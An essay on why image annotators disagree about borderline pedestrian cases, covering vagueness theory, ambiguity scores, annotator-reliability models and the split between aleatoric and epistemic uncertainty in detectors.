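Annotators have to label borderline cases before philosophers agree on whether those cases have a correct answer. In a study of disagreement between annotators, Schwirten and colleagues explain why many guides have a one-foot rule. A guide may define pedestrians as people who walk or stand, and riders as people who ride a bike or scooter. These definitions don't cover someone sitting on a bike at a red light, so the guide adds that anyone with at least one foot on the ground is a pedestrian.

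The rule draws a sharp line in the scooter series that everyone can know. The man is a pedestrian up to situation 999, because his foot still presses on the ground, and a rider in situation 1,000. The line is oddly placed, because someone who kicks a scooter along at 15 km/h changes class with every kick, and a runner photographed with both feet in the air is a rider if the annotator takes the rule literally. Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov regard arbitrariness as the main feature of choices about where to draw such a line. That seems right for the choice between situations 412 and 413, but not for the choice between 1% and 99%, because someone who is about to ride off will soon move much faster than someone on foot.

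The rule also makes the label depend on whether the image shows enough of a foot to tell if it is on the ground. Schwirten and colleagues print one photograph in which the right foot is on the ground but barely visible, and another in which nobody can tell whether the left foot is touching the ground. Under the rule, the first is hard but determinate and the second is underdetermined. Even an unobstructed shoe can be too small in the image to show whether it touches the ground. If a man 1.75 metres tall is 50 pixels tall in the image, each pixel covers 3.5 centimetres, so a two-centimetre gap under his sole is smaller than a pixel.

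The rule turns a borderline case into an underdetermined input. Another camera or the next frame might now settle the label, which no observation could have done before. This is usually progress, but it can increase the number of ambiguous images, because the label now depends on the person's feet, and parked cars hide feet far more often than cameras record people halfway onto a scooter.

Schwirten and colleagues consider adding a default class for anyone whose legs are not both visible. This would make more images determinate, but the label would no longer describe the person. If the default were "rider" and two cameras photographed a pedestrian at the same instant, the correct label would be "pedestrian" for the picture that shows both his legs and "rider" for the one that doesn't. The researchers also warn that annotators can't remember a very long guide, so each added rule may cause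 new label errors.

They conclude that no finite set of rules will cover every imaginable case. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this feature of our concepts "open texture". A definition may settle every doubt its writers had in mind and still fail when something new turns up. In 1945 Waismann compared the possibilities that a description leaves open to a horizon: "However far I go, I shall always carry this horizon with me." Suppose motorised skates become popular. Someone wearing them is a pedestrian with a foot on the ground if a skate counts as a shoe, but a rider if it counts as a vehicle. A guide whose writers had never seen such skates would probably not settle the question, even if they had carefully measured the feet of people on scooters.

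### Where the borderline cases begin

When the scooter carries 1% of the man's weight, an annotator who calls him a rider has made a mistake. At 40%, careful people can disagree. But nobody can say at what percentage disagreement stops being a mistake, so the line between hard cases and borderline ones is itself unclear. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness. The sorites argument applies equally to "clearly a pedestrian" and "pedestrian".

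This is a problem for any theory with a middle category, because the theory replaces one troublesome boundary with two. Degree theorists have infinitely many boundaries, and Mark Sainsbury objects that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it". A supervaluationist who allows lines from 5% to 90% has to explain what is wrong with a line at 4.9%. Dinis (2017), in *Old and New Approaches to the Sorites Paradox*, reports the complaint that supervaluationism offers little explanation of what makes a line acceptable.

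Some philosophers, including Crispin Wright, think higher-order vagueness is an illusion. They point out that ordinary speakers never talk about borderline borderline cases. Defenders of higher-order vagueness reply that the phrase makes sense, but people avoid it because it is confusing.

Either way, a tester needs a rule for sorting images into hard and borderline ones. Two testers who agree on every fact about the man's weight and feet could exclude different photographs without either making an error. They can stipulate a cutoff, but they should then check how much the result changes when they move it.

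### Vagueness about safety

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, apply theories of vagueness to a much larger question, what it means for an AI system to be safe. They match three theories with three ways of responding to unclear goals:

- Epistemicism goes with the belief that a right goal exists and developers lack information about it. The matching response is to learn people's preferences from their behaviour.
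- Ontic incomparabilism is the view that there is no objective basis for preferring one definition of a concept to another. It goes with pluralism about values, and the response is refusal, in which people reject a system as unsuitable.
- Semantic indeterminism is the view that a concept is only as definite as a community's agreement about it. It goes with treating concepts such as fairness as fuzzy, and the response is to check whether outcomes are equitable.

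Dobbe and colleagues think each response is only partial. They want developers to deliberate with the people a system affects and to leave room for dissent.

The matches are loose, because someone can believe that "heap" has a hidden boundary without believing that behaviour reveals what people value. Dobbe and colleagues also write that, for an epistemicist, more information may help reveal where the boundary is, which Williamson denies. On their version, a manager might reasonably pay for ten thousand more votes on whether the man with the scooter is a pedestrian, but on Williamson's she would learn only how people vote.

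Their case for deliberation doesn't depend on these matches. Measuring a wheelchair won't settle whether its user should count as a pedestrian or a rider, and people who use wheelchairs have a good claim to be asked.

### If there is a hidden answer

Suppose that epistemicism is true and the man in situation 412 is a pedestrian. The reference label "pedestrian" would be correct, but the annotator who chose it would only have been lucky. Neither more votes nor a better camera would reveal the answer. If one detector outputs "pedestrian" and another "rider", one of them may really be better on this image, but no test could show which. The tester would have the same options as if there were no answer: extend the guide or exclude the image. The case would still differ in practice from the distant shape, because driving closer helps to identify the shape but wouldn't settle whether the man on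 the scooter is a pedestrian.

Written guides can also have gaps. If a guide requires both feet on the ground for one class and both on the vehicle for the other, a man with one foot on each is plainly in neither class. An epistemicist can agree, because the gap doesn't depend on a hidden boundary.

If ordinary vague words have hidden sharp boundaries, as epistemicists hold, a borderline case can't be defined as one to which the rule assigns no label. Suppose a photograph shows exactly how the man's weight is distributed. If "pedestrian" has a hidden sharp boundary, every situation that could have produced the photograph gets the same label. The image is then determinate by the formal definition, and since many people will get it wrong, it is also hard, like the picture of the woman in the dark coat. To distinguish borderline cases from hard but determinate ones, an epistemicist has to define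 a borderline case as one whose label nobody could come to know through observation or careful use of the existing rule.

This version makes it important for a tester not to give up on an image too early, because someone else may know the answer even if nobody in the room does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that one can find where a snake's tail begins by tracing down from the rib cage, even though the question sounds as if it has no answer.

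If epistemicism is true, developers also can't say that a detector made no mistake on a borderline image, only that nobody can show that it did. Suppose a detector is clearly wrong on 5 of 100 images, and 10 others are borderline. Under epistemicism, its real error rate is a single number between 5% and 15%, but nobody can ever work out which. The detector has no single real error rate if there is no fact of the matter about the borderline images.

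Testers can still detect some mistakes on borderline cases. If a detector labels the man a rider when the scooter carries 30% of his weight and a pedestrian when it carries 60%, at least one label is wrong wherever the boundary lies. Epistemicists and supervaluationists can agree on that, but a tester who excludes both images will miss the mistake.

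## Using human judgments to tell ambiguous images from hard ones

Annotators' answers are the easiest evidence to get about which images are ambiguous, because many projects already collect several answers per object. But the image, the question or the annotators themselves can cause a split vote, and the vote looks the same in each case.

### A score for disagreement

Schwirten and colleagues turn the answers to one question, whether the boxed object is a human being, into an ambiguity score between 0 and 1. Annotators can answer "yes", "no" or that they cannot tell. Let p be the share of "yes" among the definite answers, and let g be the fraction of annotators who gave a definite answer. Then

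ambiguity = 1 − g × 2 × |p − 1/2|

With ten annotators, five "yes" and five "no" answers give p = 0.5, so the score is 1. Nine "yes" and one "no" give a score of 0.2. If six answer "yes" and four cannot tell, p is 1 because nobody answered "no", but g is 0.6, so the score is 0.4. If nobody gives a definite answer, the score is 1 by definition.

Entropy, a common measure of how spread out a set of answers is, would instead be zero in that last case, because ten people who all answer that they cannot tell have given the same answer. In *Garbage in, Garbage out*, a thesis that describes the same experiments in more detail, Scholz (2024) compares the two measures and finds that they rank such objects in almost the opposite order.

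Klugmann, Mahmood and colleagues (2024), in *No Need to Sacrifice Data Quality for Quantity*, give "can't solve" answers even more weight because they think even a few such answers are strong evidence of ambiguity. They replace g with a factor that falls to 0.4 when two annotators in ten can't solve the task, and to 0.16 when four can't. Six "yes" answers and four "can't solve" answers then score 0.84 instead of 0.4. The ten answers give no reason to prefer one score to the other, so a tester can't use a threshold set for one formula with the other.

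Under either formula, the woman in the dark coat can get the same score as the distant shape. Annotators in a hurry may see only the wall behind her, and if five of the ten answer "no", she scores 1. The distant shape also scores 1 if five annotators guess that it is a person and five guess that it isn't. If nine of the ten missed the woman, her score would be only 0.2, and the majority label would be wrong. The man with one foot on his scooter scores close to 0 under any labelling guide, because nobody doubts that he is a person. He would score high only if annotators were asked whether he is a pedestrian or a rider.

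More elaborate statistics on the same answers don't solve this. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) splits the error in a label into three parts:

error = difficulty of the item + tendency of the annotator + noise of the occasion

The noise can be large. *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026) describes a project that sorts camera frames by how much cloud hides the view. When the reference annotator relabelled 232 frames after about three months, 54% of the labels changed, though rarely by more than one class. Repeated labels can help a tester estimate this noise and allow for it. But the difficulty term covers both ambiguous and degraded inputs, so it still wouldn't distinguish the woman from the distant shape.

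A tester cannot use classifiers' failures as a sign of difficulty either, because Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, found wrong labels on 61% of the photographs that 66 classifiers all got wrong.

### Training without the disputed pedestrians

Schwirten and colleagues used their score to test whether a detector learns better without disputed examples. The EuroCity Persons dataset has one label per object and no record of votes, so they used a neural network to estimate how annotators would have answered. They then trained the same detector twice, once on all the labelled objects and once without those that scored 0.65 or more (about 8.6%, according to Scholz). They tested both detectors on the dataset's validation images, first with every object and then without the objects above a threshold of 0.65 or 0.5.

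They measured performance by log-average miss rate, which averages a detector's miss rate over nine settings, from one false alarm per hundred images to one per image. On the full test, the detector trained on the pruned data did better on three of the benchmark's four subsets, including small figures and mostly visible people. It did worse on people who were 40 to 80% hidden.

Scholz reports that, on the full test, pruning reduced false alarms from 2,929 to 1,982, but misses rose from 3,001 to 3,652. A developer of emergency braking might not want to accept 651 more misses in exchange for 947 fewer false alarms.

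Training without the removed examples made the detector worse at finding hidden people, which suggests that filtering by score had removed not just undecidable shapes but also people whom a careful observer could recognise. Removing only undecidable shapes should have done little harm to the detector's ability to find real people. Scores rise as more of the body is hidden, and around a score of 0.79 almost half the objects are tagged as more than 80% hidden. Scholz inspected the images and found many people behind parked vehicles with only their heads visible, who score high but are "not necessarily highly ambiguous". Annotators in a hurry may disagree about a head above a car roof even though it belongs to a person, and a detector trained on few such examples is likely to miss them.

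Another possible explanation is that the annotators who labeled the test images had the same difficulties with them. If they boxed an undecidable shape as a person, a detector trained on similar boxes gets credit for repeating their guess. This would explain why the pruned detector no longer did worse on hidden people once the test excluded everything that scored 0.5 or more. But this stricter test also excludes many of the real heads behind cars, so its result doesn't show which explanation is right. Finding out how many of the extra misses were people would require independent evidence, such as lidar or later frames.

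The estimated votes are another weakness. Klugmann and colleagues, who developed the method, tested it on crops from the same dataset, each judged 20 times by players of online games in exchange for in-game currency. On 3,473 test crops, the network's top answer matched the majority answer 91.8% of the time. But on the 290 crops where the majority answer was "can't solve", the network gave that answer only 55.2% of the time. It may still have given many of the rest a high ambiguity score, but it was much less reliable on the kind of object that the pruning was meant to remove.

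### Looking for longer

A tester can learn more by changing the conditions and checking whether the answers change. The simplest change is to give annotators more time. They should then agree on the woman in the dark coat, but not on the distant shape or the man on the scooter.

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, measured how viewing time affects recognition. They made 147 images of 51 objects, some upright and some rotated into odd positions, and tested 24 people. Half of them saw each image for 40 milliseconds and the other half for 150, followed by flickering noise that interrupted further visual processing. Participants then chose between two names, one of which was always correct. Afterwards they saw the same images for as long as they liked, averaging two seconds.

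| Observer | Upright objects, % correct | Rotated objects, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, unlimited time | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| Best network trained only on images | 100 | 70.1 |

If a rotated object got right and wrong answers at these average rates, and we treated the two names as "yes" and "no", its ambiguity score would be 0.60 after 40 milliseconds, 0.23 after 150 milliseconds and 0.02 with unlimited time. The picture is the same each time, so the early disagreement came from the short viewing time. The annotators who answered a million questions about EuroCity Persons crops averaged 0.9 seconds per answer, less than half the time these observers took when they had no time limit.

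The best image-only network was about as accurate on rotated objects as people who had 40 milliseconds to look, but the networks tended to share mistakes with each other rather than with people. For example, they mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because of the stretcher's thin legs, while most people recognised it even after a brief look. People with enough time were almost always right, so these were errors on hard but determinate inputs.

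The comparison somewhat understates the networks' accuracy, because Ollikka and colleagues chose almost half of the rotated images from those that another network had misclassified. On the rest, the best image-only network reached 82%, and people were still close to 100%. Among models that handle both images and text, GPT-4o scored 84.8% on rotated objects, and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7%, close to the human figure. Developers have since released several generations of stronger models, so the experiment is better evidence about human viewing time than about what current systems can recognise.

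Some pictures take people seconds to recognise. In *What Takes the Brain so Long*, Benoni, Harari and Ullman (2020) studied minimal images, which are small, coarse crops that people can no longer recognise if the size or resolution is reduced any further. They showed ten of these crops to 332 students, assigning each student one viewing time, and asked what the object was. When a scrambled picture followed the crop, 18% of answers were right after 200 milliseconds, 45% after half a second and 60% after two seconds. With unlimited time, 69% were right.

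Extra time helped with some crops much more than others. The share of students who recognised a pair of glasses rose from 13% to 91%, but only 51% recognised the horse even with unlimited time. Guessing would produce about 51% if the students had chosen between "horse" and "dog", but they had to think of the name themselves, and half of them would be unlikely to think of a horse if the crop fitted many other things equally well. A tester who suspects that votes are guesses can therefore learn a lot by removing the answer options, although people can still guess the right name when it is the obvious one.

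The students were also more confident when they were right, averaging 4.97 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.82 when they gave a wrong name. These averages don't rule out confident mistakes on particular images.

### More votes and more evidence

Many projects respond to disagreement by asking more people, but this does not always settle it. In *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (2025), a paper about image generators that confuse the meanings of a word, annotators judged whether generated pictures showed more than one meaning. Three annotators judged each picture at first, and as many as nine did if fewer than 70% of them agreed (60% for the last two rounds). For 9,496 pictures, even nine annotators did not reach the required agreement. One of the hard examples in the paper is a picture for the word "pot", which can mean a flower pot, a teapot or a saucepan. Asking a tenth annotator wouldn't make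 it clearer which meaning the picture shows.

Showing people more of an image can help them recognise an object when giving them more time doesn't. Benoni and colleagues also tested slightly larger crops of the same ten objects. With unlimited time, students recognised 93% of the larger crops, compared with 69% of the minimal ones. When students saw the larger crops for only 200 milliseconds, followed by a scrambled picture, they recognised 34%. A tester who used the larger crops with the short viewing time would have wrongly concluded that the pictures still lacked enough information to identify the objects.

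It is therefore best to give people more time with the first frame before showing them a later one. A later frame can settle what the distant shape is, but it would also settle the case of the woman in the dark coat, so agreement after seeing it doesn't show whether the first frame was enough. The tester also needs different people for the two steps, because someone who has watched the shape step off the kerb will find it hard to judge what the earlier frame showed on its own.

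### New rules and stated reasons

A tester can find out whether a disagreement is about the category by showing two groups the same photograph with different rules. One group is told that anyone with a foot on the ground is a pedestrian, and the other that anyone standing or sitting on a scooter is a rider. If everyone in the first group answers "pedestrian" and everyone in the second answers "rider", they all see the same scene, and the earlier disagreement was about the category. If the first group is still divided, the photograph probably doesn't show the foot clearly enough.

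This only works if the rule is precise enough to settle the cases people disagree about. The cloud project's written rules distinguished "substantial cloud overlap" from "mostly or completely hidden". Even so, when volunteers or other labellers voted on frames that the reference annotator had called cloudy, 59% of the votes were for "obscured" and only 21% for "cloudy". A view that is three-quarters hidden arguably fits both phrases. *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* attributes the disagreement to cloud texture, haze and light, which people interpret differently. A limit stated as a percentage might remove some of the disagreement, and the rest would be better evidence about the pictures themselves.

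A tester can also ask annotators what made a case difficult. In *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026), which is not about images, two trained graduate students labelled 40 samples for each of four tasks. They worked in batches of 20, with breaks and no time limit, to try to rule out haste. They then rated how blurred the boundaries between neighbouring categories had felt and how hard it was to distinguish categories further apart. Two people's impressions are weak evidence, but the procedure would suit photographs too. An annotator who has taken as long as she wants over a picture can report whether she would need another picture or a clearer rule to label it.

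In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams, only three of whom had worked with images. They trace annotation problems to error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the annotator's identity, and argue that problems with similar results can require different changes to the annotation process. By "ambiguity" they mean a fault in the instructions, which is close to a borderline case, and by "impossibility" they mean a problem with the item itself, as with an underdetermined input.

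Discussion can bring out reasons for disagreement that a vote doesn't record. *Data Annotations as Pedagogical Hints* (2026) describes students who labelled pictures of skin lesions and discussed their disagreements. Most found that this helped them understand why people label the same picture differently. Most also reported consensus in their group, but a substantial minority reported limited consistency. Several asked for clearer guidelines, though these may not remove every disagreement.

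When experts argue over an image, the tester should record how the argument ended as well as who won. If one expert points to a sleeve in the picture taken at dusk and the others then see it too, the picture was hard, and the experts now have its answer. If they give up on the scooter because the guide doesn't cover it, they have found a borderline case. If they agree to call the distant shape a person because it is near a crossing, where people are more common than posts, they have agreed only on the odds. The image is still underdetermined unless those odds meet the threshold the tester set in advance.

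### Working out whom to trust

Some projects give more weight to reliable annotators instead of questioning annotators again. According to Klugmann and colleagues, most probabilistic methods for this take inspiration from one that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. That method assumes that each item has exactly one true class and that each annotator has a table of error rates, such as the probability of answering "post" when the true class is "person". It also assumes that, given the true class, annotators make their errors independently of each other.

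At the start, nobody knows the true classes or the error rates, so the method estimates each from the other:

1. Use the shares of votes as a first estimate of each item's class.
2. Compare each annotator's answers with these estimates to get the annotator's error rates.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate the probability of each class.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 is Bayes' rule:

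P(class k | answers) ∝ P(k) × P(first answer | k) × P(second answer | k) × …

Suppose that people and posts are equally common. One careful annotator, who is right 95% of the time, labels the woman in the dark coat "person". Two hasty ones, who are each right 60% of the time, label her "post". The odds in favour of "person" are 95/5 × 40/60 × 40/60, or about 8.4 to 1. This is a probability of 89%, so the careful annotator's label rightly outweighs the other two.

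The same arithmetic gives badly misleading results on a borderline case. Suppose ten annotators each label 90% of clear images correctly, and six of them call the man on the scooter a pedestrian while four call him a rider. Each "pedestrian" answer multiplies the odds by nine and each "rider" answer divides them by nine, so the odds are 9² to 1 and the probability of "pedestrian" is 98.8%. With a hundred such annotators and the same split, the odds are 9²⁰ to 1. Asking more people makes the result look more certain even though they are split in the same proportion.

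The distant shape does have a true class, but the method can be just as overconfident about it. The method assumes that an annotator's error rates depend on the true class and not on the picture, so it treats someone who recognises 90% of posts as 90% reliable even on a post a few pixels tall.

Borderline cases also affect the results for clear images. Suppose a fifth of the images are borderline, and one annotator consistently reads the category differently from the majority. The method counts all her answers on the borderline images as errors, so it estimates her accuracy at 80% at most, even though she may be the most careful annotator on the project. On a clear image with two possible classes, her answer then changes the odds by a factor of at most 4, compared with 99 for an annotator whose estimated accuracy is 99%.

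Later versions of the method also estimate how difficult each item is. This should help with the distant shape, because answers about a very difficult item barely move the probability from one half. But the method then treats the man on the scooter as a very difficult item too, with one right answer that nobody can find. Developers who use the software are therefore adopting Williamson's view of vagueness, even if they haven't thought about it.

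Scholz objects to a related model of annotators because it assumes a single true label, which he thinks pedestrian images often lack. Klugmann and colleagues avoid this assumption by estimating the distribution of answers. They start with one imaginary vote each for "yes", "no" and "can't solve", then add the real votes. After six "yes" and four "no" answers, the estimated chance that the next annotator answers "yes" is 7/13, or 54%, which describes a divided crowd much better than 98.8%. However, they treat all annotators alike, so two hasty people can again outvote a careful one. We also can't tell from the 54% why people disagree.

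### When people agree

Annotators can agree on a wrong label because, as Harvey and colleagues point out, they may share a mistaken assumption or misread unclear instructions in the same way. Showing an image only briefly can have a similar effect. In the experiment by Ollikka and colleagues, most people who saw certain rotated objects for 40 milliseconds chose the wrong name, and a jellyfish could be mistaken for a lampshade because their outlines are similar. If nearly everyone had chosen "lampshade", the jellyfish image would have had a low ambiguity score and a wrong label.

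A tester who re-examines only the images with high scores will overlook such cases, but those images are still a sensible place to begin. In the EuroCity Persons test data, 7.3% of the objects, or roughly 1,500, scored above the 0.65 threshold. Five annotators who each spent a minute on each of these would need about 125 hours in total. The tester should also re-examine a random sample of the objects on which annotators agreed, since some of those objects will have wrong labels.

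Discussion can also produce agreement without new insight. If the most experienced annotator speaks first, the others may defer, and their unanimous answer is worth little more than one opinion. The tester can reduce this risk by collecting written answers and reasons before the discussion and asking everyone again in private afterwards. A change of mind is more convincing if the annotator can name a cue she had missed.

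A stronger check uses images whose answers the tester knows from another source. Suppose a car filmed 100 distant shapes as it drove towards them, and the later frames show that 50 were people and 50 were posts. Annotators see only the early frames. If a longer look or a discussion raises the number they get right from 55 to 90, the early frames contained the answer for most of the shapes. If they come to agree on 90 of the shapes but are right about only 52 of the 100, they have probably just persuaded one another.

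No such check exists for the man on the scooter, because no later frame shows which class he belonged to in this one. If experts discuss him and agree on a label, they have in effect made a new rule. Someone then has to add it to the labelling guide, or the next annotators may settle on a different one.

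## Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Suppose a detector gives the distant shape a 50% chance of being a person. This may be the best possible estimate, because half of all shapes that look like this are people and the rest are posts. Or the detector may have seen so few such shapes in training that 50% is little more than a guess. Researchers call uncertainty from the mix of people and posts *aleatoric*, meaning related to chance, and uncertainty from the lack of examples *epistemic*, meaning related to knowledge. Most of the example images do not fit a rule that ambiguous images cause aleatoric uncertainty and hard ones cause epistemic uncertainty.

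### Chance and ignorance

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare the question of whether a tossed coin will land on heads or tails with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". Someone who knows no Swahili may be equally unsure about both. A dictionary would settle the meaning of the word, but even the best model of the coin gives only probabilities.

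For a classifier, let p(y | x) be the true distribution of labels y for an input x. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, describes aleatoric uncertainty as the uncertainty that someone who knew p(y | x) perfectly would still face. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing p(y | x). A classifier can have both at once. For example, a weather forecaster who is sure that the chance of rain is 50% has only aleatoric uncertainty about whether it will rain, but one who estimates the chance at 20% from very little data also has epistemic uncertainty, because the estimate itself is doubtful.

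Engineers used these terms before they became popular in machine learning. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, a paper on structural safety, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory if she doesn't. Two engineers with different budgets could therefore classify the same uncertainty differently without either being wrong.

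*What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) helped popularize the distinction in machine learning. It defines epistemic uncertainty as "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data". The paper's network assigned a class to every pixel of a street scene and estimated both kinds of uncertainty. The aleatoric estimate rose at the edges of objects and for objects far from the camera. In a picture where the network missed a footpath, the epistemic estimate was high but the aleatoric estimate was not. These results fit well with the tempting equation of aleatoric uncertainty with ambiguous inputs and epistemic uncertainty with hard but determinate ones. A distant object may be too small to identify, while a footpath is usually plain to a careful observer.

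Kendall and Gal expected large image datasets to remove most epistemic uncertainty. They also warned that a system can't use aleatoric uncertainty alone to recognise inputs unlike its training data.

### Splitting the entropy

The usual way to measure the two kinds starts with several models. A developer can train the same network repeatedly from different random starting points, or, as Kendall and Gal did, run one network many times with different parts of it randomly switched off. The models' predictions are then averaged, and the entropy of the average measures the total uncertainty. With two classes, one of which has probability p, entropy in bits is

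H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit when p is 0.5, and zero when p is 0 or 1. If θ stands for the choice of model, the total splits into two parts:

H(average prediction) = average of H(each model's prediction) + I(y; θ)

total = aleatoric + epistemic

The last term, I(y; θ), is the mutual information between the label and the model. It is the number of bits by which uncertainty about the label would fall, on average, for someone who learned which model was right. Here is the split for two equally weighted models:

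| Model A, probability of "person" | Model B, probability of "person" | Total, bits | Aleatoric, bits | Epistemic, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

If both models give 0.5, learning which one is right doesn't help predict the label, so the whole bit of uncertainty is aleatoric. If one gives 1 and the other 0, learning which is right would settle the label, so the whole bit is epistemic. The average prediction is 0.5 in both cases, so a user who sees only the average can't tell which kind of uncertainty it reflects.

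Researchers disagree about whether the second row shows high epistemic uncertainty. ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* describes a learner that has narrowed the possible models to two, one giving 0 and one giving 1. Researchers who measure epistemic uncertainty by how much the possible models disagree put it at the maximum. Others hold that it should shrink as the learner rules out models, so it should be close to zero when only two remain.

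The formula gives an odd result for a learner that has ruled out nothing and considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely. This learner's total uncertainty is also 1 bit, but the formula counts only 0.28 bits of it as epistemic and the other 0.72 as aleatoric. The learner that knows less therefore has less epistemic uncertainty on this measure. Disagreement shows how much the choice of model affects this prediction, not how much the learner still has to find out.

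### The distant shape and the second frame

Suppose a developer has trained on so many distant shapes that every model correctly gives a probability of 0.5. A detector that sees one frame then has 1 bit of uncertainty, all of it aleatoric, and training on more labeled single frames won't reduce it.

Suppose the detector also sees a second frame, and that 60% of people visibly move between the frames while posts never do. The shape moves 30% of the time, and when it does, it must be a person. The other 70% of the time it stays still, and the chance that it is a person falls to 0.2/0.7, or about 29%, which leaves 0.86 bits of uncertainty. Averaged over both cases, 0.60 bits remain, so the second frame removes two fifths of the uncertainty that was irreducible with one frame.

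*JUCAL* notes that one can reduce aleatoric uncertainty by measuring additional features and adding them to x. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) defines uncertainty as aleatoric if one treats it as irreducible "within the chosen modelling framework". So we learn little from calling uncertainty about the distant shape "irreducible" until we specify which observations are available.

It is not always obvious whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic. Kheirandish, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Deep Learning Classification with Noise in Discrete Inputs*, suggest that uncertainty from a measurement error is epistemic if repeating the measurement reduces the error, and aleatoric otherwise. The uncertainty would then be epistemic for a car driving towards the shape, which repeats its measurement many times a second, but aleatoric for a tester who has only the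 stored frame. ICLR Blogposts raises the same problem for a chatbot that can ask follow-up questions, since the conversation so far may not determine the answer but the user's next reply might.

Different fields also use the terms differently. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review of the terms from a physicist's point of view, explains that risk assessors think about collecting different types of data. In machine learning, epistemic uncertainty usually means what a larger training set would reduce. A risk assessor might therefore call the uncertainty about the distant shape epistemic because a longer lens would resolve it, while a machine-learning researcher calls it aleatoric because training on a million more blurred shapes would not.

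Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that adding features tends to reduce aleatoric uncertainty but increase epistemic uncertainty, because the model becomes harder to fit and needs more data. A detector given the extra frame, for example, also has to learn how people and posts change from one frame to the next. If the developer has only a few labelled videos, the detector's predictions for the distant shape may at first be less reliable than they were with one frame.

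### Inconsistent posters

Suppose half the annotators put a pedestrian box on every poster and the other half never do. A model trained on many such labels will learn to give each poster a 50% chance of being labelled "pedestrian". All copies of the model will agree, so the formula gives 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty, the same result as for the distant shape.

But adding one sentence to the guide and having the annotators relabel the posters would end the inconsistency, without any new observation of the street. Recording the annotator's name with each label would also remove the uncertainty, since each annotator is consistent. The name would work like an added feature, although it carries no information about what was in front of the camera.

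*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) proposes a third kind of uncertainty that suits this case better: *ontological* uncertainty, which is about whether the variables, categories and type of model are adequate. The man with one foot on his scooter is also an example if the guide has no label for him. The entropy formula can't measure ontological uncertainty because it takes the list of classes as given and divides all of the uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts.

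### Confident mistakes

The woman in the dark coat should be a clear example of epistemic uncertainty, because the picture contains the answer and a better detector would find it. But the formula can misclassify this example in two ways.

Hasty annotators may have labelled the training images. If half of them overlook people like her, the true distribution of labels is even, and a perfectly trained model gives 0.5. *JUCAL*, like many other sources, counts this label noise as aleatoric uncertainty. Someone who knew exactly how often hasty annotators miss such people could be certain that she is a person and still be unsure what the next annotator will write. The formula measures uncertainty about the label, which is the same as uncertainty about what is in the street only if the labels are reliable.

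Alternatively, the training labels may all be correct, but the training data may include hardly anyone in dark clothes at dusk. Every copy of the model may then give "person" a probability of 0.01, as in the last row of the table. The total uncertainty is 0.08 bits, and the epistemic part is zero. The models have had too little training on such cases, but the formula measures epistemic uncertainty only by how much the models disagree, and here they all give the same probability.

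Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that single networks can be confident in this way. Their examples are two test photographs that EfficientNet, a well-known image classifier, misclassified as "typewriter keyboard" with 83% certainty and "stone wall" with 88%. Kendall and Gal begin their paper with a more serious failure, in which a driver died in May 2016 after a driver-assistance system confused the white side of a trailer with bright sky. They suggest that the system might have avoided the disaster if it had assigned high uncertainty to its mistaken prediction. That would require the uncertainty estimate to rise on the images that the system gets wrong, which it may not do when an image is hard but determinate.

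### More than two quantities

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that such confusions are to be expected because researchers use the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for many more than two quantities. They trace several of these quantities to work by Kendall, Gal and their co-authors.

For aleatoric uncertainty, the quantity people usually want is the entropy that a model's prediction would still have after unlimited further training data. Bickford Smith and colleagues list three other quantities that go by the same name:

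- the randomness of the process that produced the training data
- the randomness of the process that produced the test data
- the average entropy of the individual models' predictions, as in the formula.

These can all differ for the woman in the dark coat. If hasty annotators labelled the training images and careful ones labelled the test images, the labels for people like her have an entropy of 1 bit in the training set and 0 bits in the test set. The average entropy of the models' predictions could be anywhere in between, depending on how much the models have learned.

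The average is especially unreliable when training data are scarce. For the learner that has ruled out nothing, it gives 0.72 bits of aleatoric uncertainty. But if every shape of this type is a post, and the learner's models can represent that, unlimited data would reduce its uncertainty to zero. The 0.72 bits are therefore only an estimate, based on no information about such shapes.

"Epistemic uncertainty" also has two meanings. It can mean how much entropy would fall with unlimited data, or it can mean uncertainty about the model's parameters. Two networks can differ in millions of parameters and still give the same prediction for every image, so uncertainty about the parameters need not make any prediction uncertain.

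Bickford Smith and colleagues propose starting from a decision instead. Let a be an action, z the unknown fact and ℓ(a, z) the loss from taking that action if that is the fact. With beliefs p about z, the uncertainty is the expected loss of the best available action:

h(p) = minimum over a of E[ℓ(a, z)]

If the action is to name a number and the loss is the squared error, h(p) is the variance. If the action is to state a probability distribution and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the true outcome, h(p) is the entropy. So entropy is the right measure for decisions with that loss, and other decisions may need a different one.

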